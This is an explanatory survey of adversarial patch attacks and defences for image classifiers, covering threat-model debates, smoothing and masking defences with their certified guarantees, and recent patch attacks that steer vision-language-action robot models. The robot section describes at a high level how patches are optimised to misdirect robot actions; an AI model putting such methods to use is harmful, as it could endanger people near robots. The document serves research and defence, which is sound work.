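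In 2018, patches were not yet clearly separated from other attacks. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) sorted attacks into those that change every pixel slightly and those that change a few pixels a lot. The second group included the one-pixel attack, eyeglass frames, stop-sign stickers and patches. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) separated patches from "sparse" attacks, in which the changed pixels need not be adjacent. By 2022 patches had their own survey, *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*. A 2025 paper on robot models, *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, defines the patch attack as "a specific type of adversarial attack" that alters a localised area of the image.

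### What real attackers have to respect

Gilmer, who had co-written *Adversarial Patch*, and colleagues gave the fullest argument against treating faint changes as the standard case. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an undetectable change, and by July 2018 they had found no compelling example. A less noticeable attack can be more useful, for instance because it stays in use longer, but an attacker who can't make an undetectable change can make a larger one.

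"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examines the scenarios that papers on defences commonly cite. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works from every angle and requires no knowledge of machine learning. A driver who alters a licence plate so that software misreads it only ensures that a person will review the photograph, so a spray that overexposes the plate would work better. A forged cheque has to convince a bank teller as well as the machine that reads it.

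Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They altered only background pixels at least a short distance from any bright stroke. The network resisted none of these attacks, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused an error after a median of six attempts. Gilmer and colleagues describe the adversarial patch as similar in spirit to the background attack.

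A larger ε would not solve this problem, because the background changes were so large by every norm that a limit high enough to allow them would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. To protect against such changes, a defender therefore has to describe them another way, such as by where they can occur.

They also object that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model gets one wrong, so a defence that raises the normal error rate makes this attack easier. The multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues raised this error rate on CIFAR-10.

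Goodfellow, one of the group, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the total number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also defended studying small perturbations as basic research on neural networks, even without a realistic attacker.

The group makes a strong case for dropping the requirement that changes be faint, but the same case applies to visible attacks other than patches. For example, covering a sign with a bag takes far less skill than designing a sticker that fools a sign classifier. A patch makes most sense for an attacker who wants the scene to look normal to passers-by or wants to cause a particular mistake.

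### Training for one limit and testing on the other

Wu and colleagues tested whether a network trained to resist faint perturbations also resists patches, as it should if the two differ only in name. They used a network that recognised the faces of ten people, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training against L∞ changes and with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

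They also developed a training attack that resembles a patch. It slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position that raises the loss most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. The rectangles used in training covered about 10% of the image. The table shows accuracy against patches of different sizes.

| Training method | No patch | 5% patch | 10% patch | 20% patch | 25% patch |
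|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 81% | 41% | 10% | 6% |
| L∞ changes, up to ε = 16 levels | 94% | 48% | 34% | 24% | 19% |
| Randomised smoothing | 99% | 62% | 36% | 25% | 16% |
| Rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels | 99% | 99% | 98% | 81% | 24% |

Adversarial training against L∞ attacks made the network more vulnerable to small patches. With a 5% patch, its accuracy was 48%, compared with 81% for the undefended network. But under a 20-step L∞ attack with ε = 8, which the training was designed for, the same kind of network still classified 74% of faces correctly, while the undefended one classified none correctly. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute this vulnerability to the mismatch between the two attacks rather than to a general failure of adversarial training.

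The gap was smaller in other tests. One network given L∞ training with a different ε and more attack steps reached 54% accuracy against 10% patches on faces. On traffic signs, L∞ training raised accuracy against 10% patches from 59% to 70%, though rectangle training raised it to 88%. When Wu and colleagues recreated the stop-sign sticker attack on 40 images, accuracy was 25% with ordinary training, 42.5% with L∞ training, 62.5% with randomised smoothing and 90.5% with rectangle training.

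Some protection carries over between kinds of attack, but far less than training on the matching kind provides. All these attacks were digital edits, made without a printer or camera. Even with rectangle training, accuracy on faces dropped to 24% when the patch covered a quarter of the image.

### Smoothing away the patch

A patch is concentrated in one place, so a defender can try to find it and remove it. Naseer and colleagues noticed that colours change unusually sharply between neighbouring pixels inside a patch. Their method, local gradients smoothing, measures this sharpness at each pixel as a number g between 0 and 1. (This gradient compares neighbouring pixels and has nothing to do with the loss.) The method divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, ignores blocks with an average g of 0.1 or less, and multiplies each pixel in the remaining blocks by

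1 − λg

With λ = 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.4 keeps only 8% of its brightness, while a pixel in a smooth area of sky keeps almost all of it.

Without a defence, patches made with Karmon and colleagues' method reduced Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.6% to 11.0% while covering only 2% of the image. With smoothing as the defence, accuracy was 70.9% on patched images and 71.1% on clean ones. Smoothing also restored the correct label for 90.5% of 1,000 images misclassified because of the toaster patch.

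These attackers did not know about the smoothing. Chiang and colleagues repeated the test with an attacker who included the smoothing step when computing the gradient, and so looked for a patch that still worked after smoothing. They tested Hayes's defence, which blanks out areas with a strong influence on the predicted label, in the same way. Their attacker could place patches only at the corners of the image. The table shows the share of images that the defended networks classified correctly.

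| Defence | Patch size | Attacker ignores the defence | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradients smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Hayes's defence | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Hayes's defence | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

Naseer and colleagues had also tested an adaptive attack, and reported that smoothing resisted it better than other defences did. Their attack used a rough approximation of the defence to compute gradients. Chiang and colleagues found that using the real smoothing step instead gave the attacker enough information to succeed.

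### Guarantees against every patch

A certified defence avoids this contest by proving that no permitted patch can change the answer. Chiang and colleagues built the first one for patches. For one patch position, they let every pixel inside the patch range from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. They then calculate the lowest and highest values that each unit in the network could produce. For example, if two inputs each lie between 0 and 1 and have weights of 2 and −1, their weighted sum lies between −1 and 2. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no patch in that position can change the answer. The defender repeats the calculation for every position.

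The calculated ranges widen at each layer, so networks need special training to keep them narrow. This takes a lot of computation, which limits the method to small networks and images. On CIFAR-10, it certified 30.8% of test images against patches covering 2.4% of the image, and accuracy on clean images was only 47.8%.

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, took a simpler approach that works with any image classifier. The defender covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's answers:

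1. The defender chooses a set of masks, usually 36, so that at least one will completely cover the patch wherever it is.
2. The classifier labels the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, the defence returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the defender takes each mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time.
4. If all the two-mask answers agree with the minority answer, the defence returns it. Otherwise, it discards that answer and tries the next one.
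5. If no minority answer passes, the defence returns the majority answer.

Suppose a photograph of a dog contains a toaster patch. Most masks leave the patch visible and the classifier outputs "toaster", but one mask hides it and the classifier outputs "dog". Adding any second mask to the image with the patch hidden still gives "dog", so the defence returns that label. An attacker might design the patch so that some other mask gives "fox". But the patch is still visible in that image, so one of the second masks will hide it and change the output to "dog". Because the outputs then disagree, the defence discards "fox".

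The guarantee has one condition. The classifier must give the correct label for the clean image under every possible pair of masks. If it does, the defence returns the correct label for any patch of the permitted size, whatever its content and position. The proof checks each point at which the defence could return a wrong label:

- **At step 2**, all the answers would have to be wrong. But one mask hides the patch, and its answer is correct.
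- **At step 4**, all the two-mask answers would have to be wrong. But one of the second masks hides the patch.
- **At step 5**, the correct label would have to be a minority answer that the defence had discarded. But once a mask hides the patch, every second mask gives the correct label, so step 4 would already have returned it.

To certify a test image, the defender only has to classify the clean image under every pair of masks. A set of 36 masks produces 666 different masked images. Certification doesn't involve running an attack, so a stronger attack can't overturn the result.

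### Figures and assumptions

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. It certified 62.1% of photographs against any square patch covering 2% of the image. It gives no guarantee for the other 37.9%, though many attacks on them could still fail. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison certified 26.0% of photographs and classified 54.6% of clean ones correctly.

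The defender has to know the maximum patch size in advance. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels on a 224-by-224 image, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. A larger patch could stick out from under every mask, and the proof would no longer apply. Overestimating the size is safer but lowers certified accuracy somewhat, because larger masks hide more of the image. Certified accuracy was 46.1% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112.

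Xiang and colleagues also tried attackers with more freedom, on 500 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs.

| What the attacker may use | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| One square patch covering 1% | 68.2% |
| Any rectangle covering up to 1% | 49.8% |
| One square patch covering 2% | 63.2% |
| Two square patches covering 1% each | 45.8% |

Masking works only because the patch has to stay in one place. Splitting the same area into two patches lowered certified accuracy by 17 percentage points. The defender then needs pairs of masks to cover the patches, and has to test four masks at a time to certify an image. Scattered pixels are even harder to cover. An attacker with 1,024 of them can put one in every 7-by-7-pixel square of the image, so masking them all would hide the picture. Masking a faint L∞ perturbation would hide it too, because the perturbation can change every pixel.

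Speed is another problem. The most accurate version took about 0.67 seconds per image. A faster version took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of photographs.

### Newer certified results

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the two rounds of masking with one, so the number of images to classify grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. The masks are arranged so that a fixed number, k, cover each possible patch. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree, the defence looks for a label that appears exactly k times. Lyu and colleagues report up to 13.4% higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. They also assume that the defender knows the patch size.

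The guarantee also depends on how accurately the classifier labels masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The original method certified 1.7% of images with one network and 4.8% with another, because ordinary training had not prepared the networks for masked signs. Training on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

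Against actual patches in the same study, the original PatchCleanser did slightly worse than no defence, with accuracies of 72.8% and 74.6% compared with 76.1% and 76.6%. The version with mask training reached 80.9% and 85.7%. These patches were digital and targeted the undefended network, so a patch designed to beat the defence might lower the last two figures, but it could not lower the certified accuracies.

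All these certificates start from a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system receives an image that may already contain a patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that PatchCleanser's check can't certify such an image after a successful attack. The check requires the prediction on every masked copy to match the prediction on the unmasked image. If the clean image was certifiable, the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which differs from the wrong label predicted for the unmasked image.

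MRCert uses up to four masks at a time to work out whether an image contains no patch, one patch or two, and applies a different test in each case. It achieved 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images, where PatchCURE, the strongest earlier defence, failed completely. The patches were 16 pixels wide, much smaller than those in the PatchCleanser tests, which covered 2% of the image, so MRCert's certified accuracy is not comparable with PatchCleanser's.

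### From detectors to robots

Later attacks on object detectors kept the same limit on the attacker but aimed to suppress a detection, as the stickers that hid stop signs from YOLO did, instead of producing a particular label like the toaster patch. Chiang and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which patches made objects invisible to detectors, and others designed patches to hide people.

Recent work has extended patches to vision-language-action models, which control robots. These models take camera images and a written instruction, usually process them with a large vision-language model, and output the robot's next movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) keeps almost the same limit on the attacker as earlier patch attacks: one pattern, up to a fixed area, replaces part of every camera frame. But the pattern has to keep working as the robot moves and the view changes, and the attacker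 measures success by how far the robot's actions go wrong.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, removed the assumption that the attacker can see the robot's entire run in advance. Their attacker sees only a short opening part, which it uses to design a fixed patch for all later frames. They place the patch where the model's attention is highest, then optimise it to make the model misidentify the object the instruction refers to and to make the robot's path more curved. The attack significantly reduced the share of tasks completed in simulation and on real robots.

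Other attacks are designed to cause a chosen movement or to work across more tasks and models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), the attacker uses an image-generating model to make natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a specified action. One version needs only the robot's predicted actions, not the model's weights. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) attaches a shared patch to the objects involved in a task. The attack worked across four groups of tasks and five robot-control models, including some the attacker had no access to.

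Studies of patch attacks on robots also need an ordinary picture as a control, because a picture of a gripper disrupted one robot model more than an optimised patch did.

### Attacks that fit neither limit

Both limits can be combined by allowing the attacker to change pixel values by at most ε inside a region that covers at most a share ρ of the image. A small ε with ρ at 100% gives the faint perturbation, while a small ρ with ε at the full brightness range gives the patch. Attacks vary continuously between these extremes, with no mathematical boundary between the two kinds.

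Some well-known attacks restrict both the region they can change and the pixel values they can use there. Brown and colleagues describe a camouflaged patch that replaces part of the scene but must stay within an L∞ distance ε of a chosen starting pattern. In their face experiments, Wu and colleagues let the training attack change values inside its rectangle by at most half the brightness range, and the resulting networks still resisted patches with no such limit. Dutta and Zhang's faint patches are confined to a region and hard to see.

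Some physical attacks also break the rule that the altered area must be one compact region. The stickers on the stop sign formed several separate rectangles. The eyeglass frames were one piece, but they were long and thin and could go in only one place on the face. A square mask large enough to hide them would also hide much of the face. The stickers and frames are easier to make than a faint perturbation, and a defender would have more trouble covering them than a square patch.

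When an attacker alters a whole object, the altered area can be within a certified defence's size limit in one frame and outside it in the next. The 3D-printed turtle had an adversarial pattern all over its shell, and the vehicle camouflage covered the entire model car. Such an object may occupy 2% of a distant photograph and satisfy the patch limit, but it can fill most of the frame as the camera approaches. This problem doesn't arise with the sticker on a camera lens, because the sticker isn't attached to anything in the scene.

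Clothing folds as the wearer moves, so it has no fixed shape. It can also fool a system without any optimisation. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shops already sell shirts printed with speed-limit signs, and that self-driving cars have to cope with people wearing them. The print covers one bounded region and can be any colour, so it meets the patch limit. But nobody designed it to fool a model, and a classifier that labels it a speed-limit sign has recognised the picture correctly.
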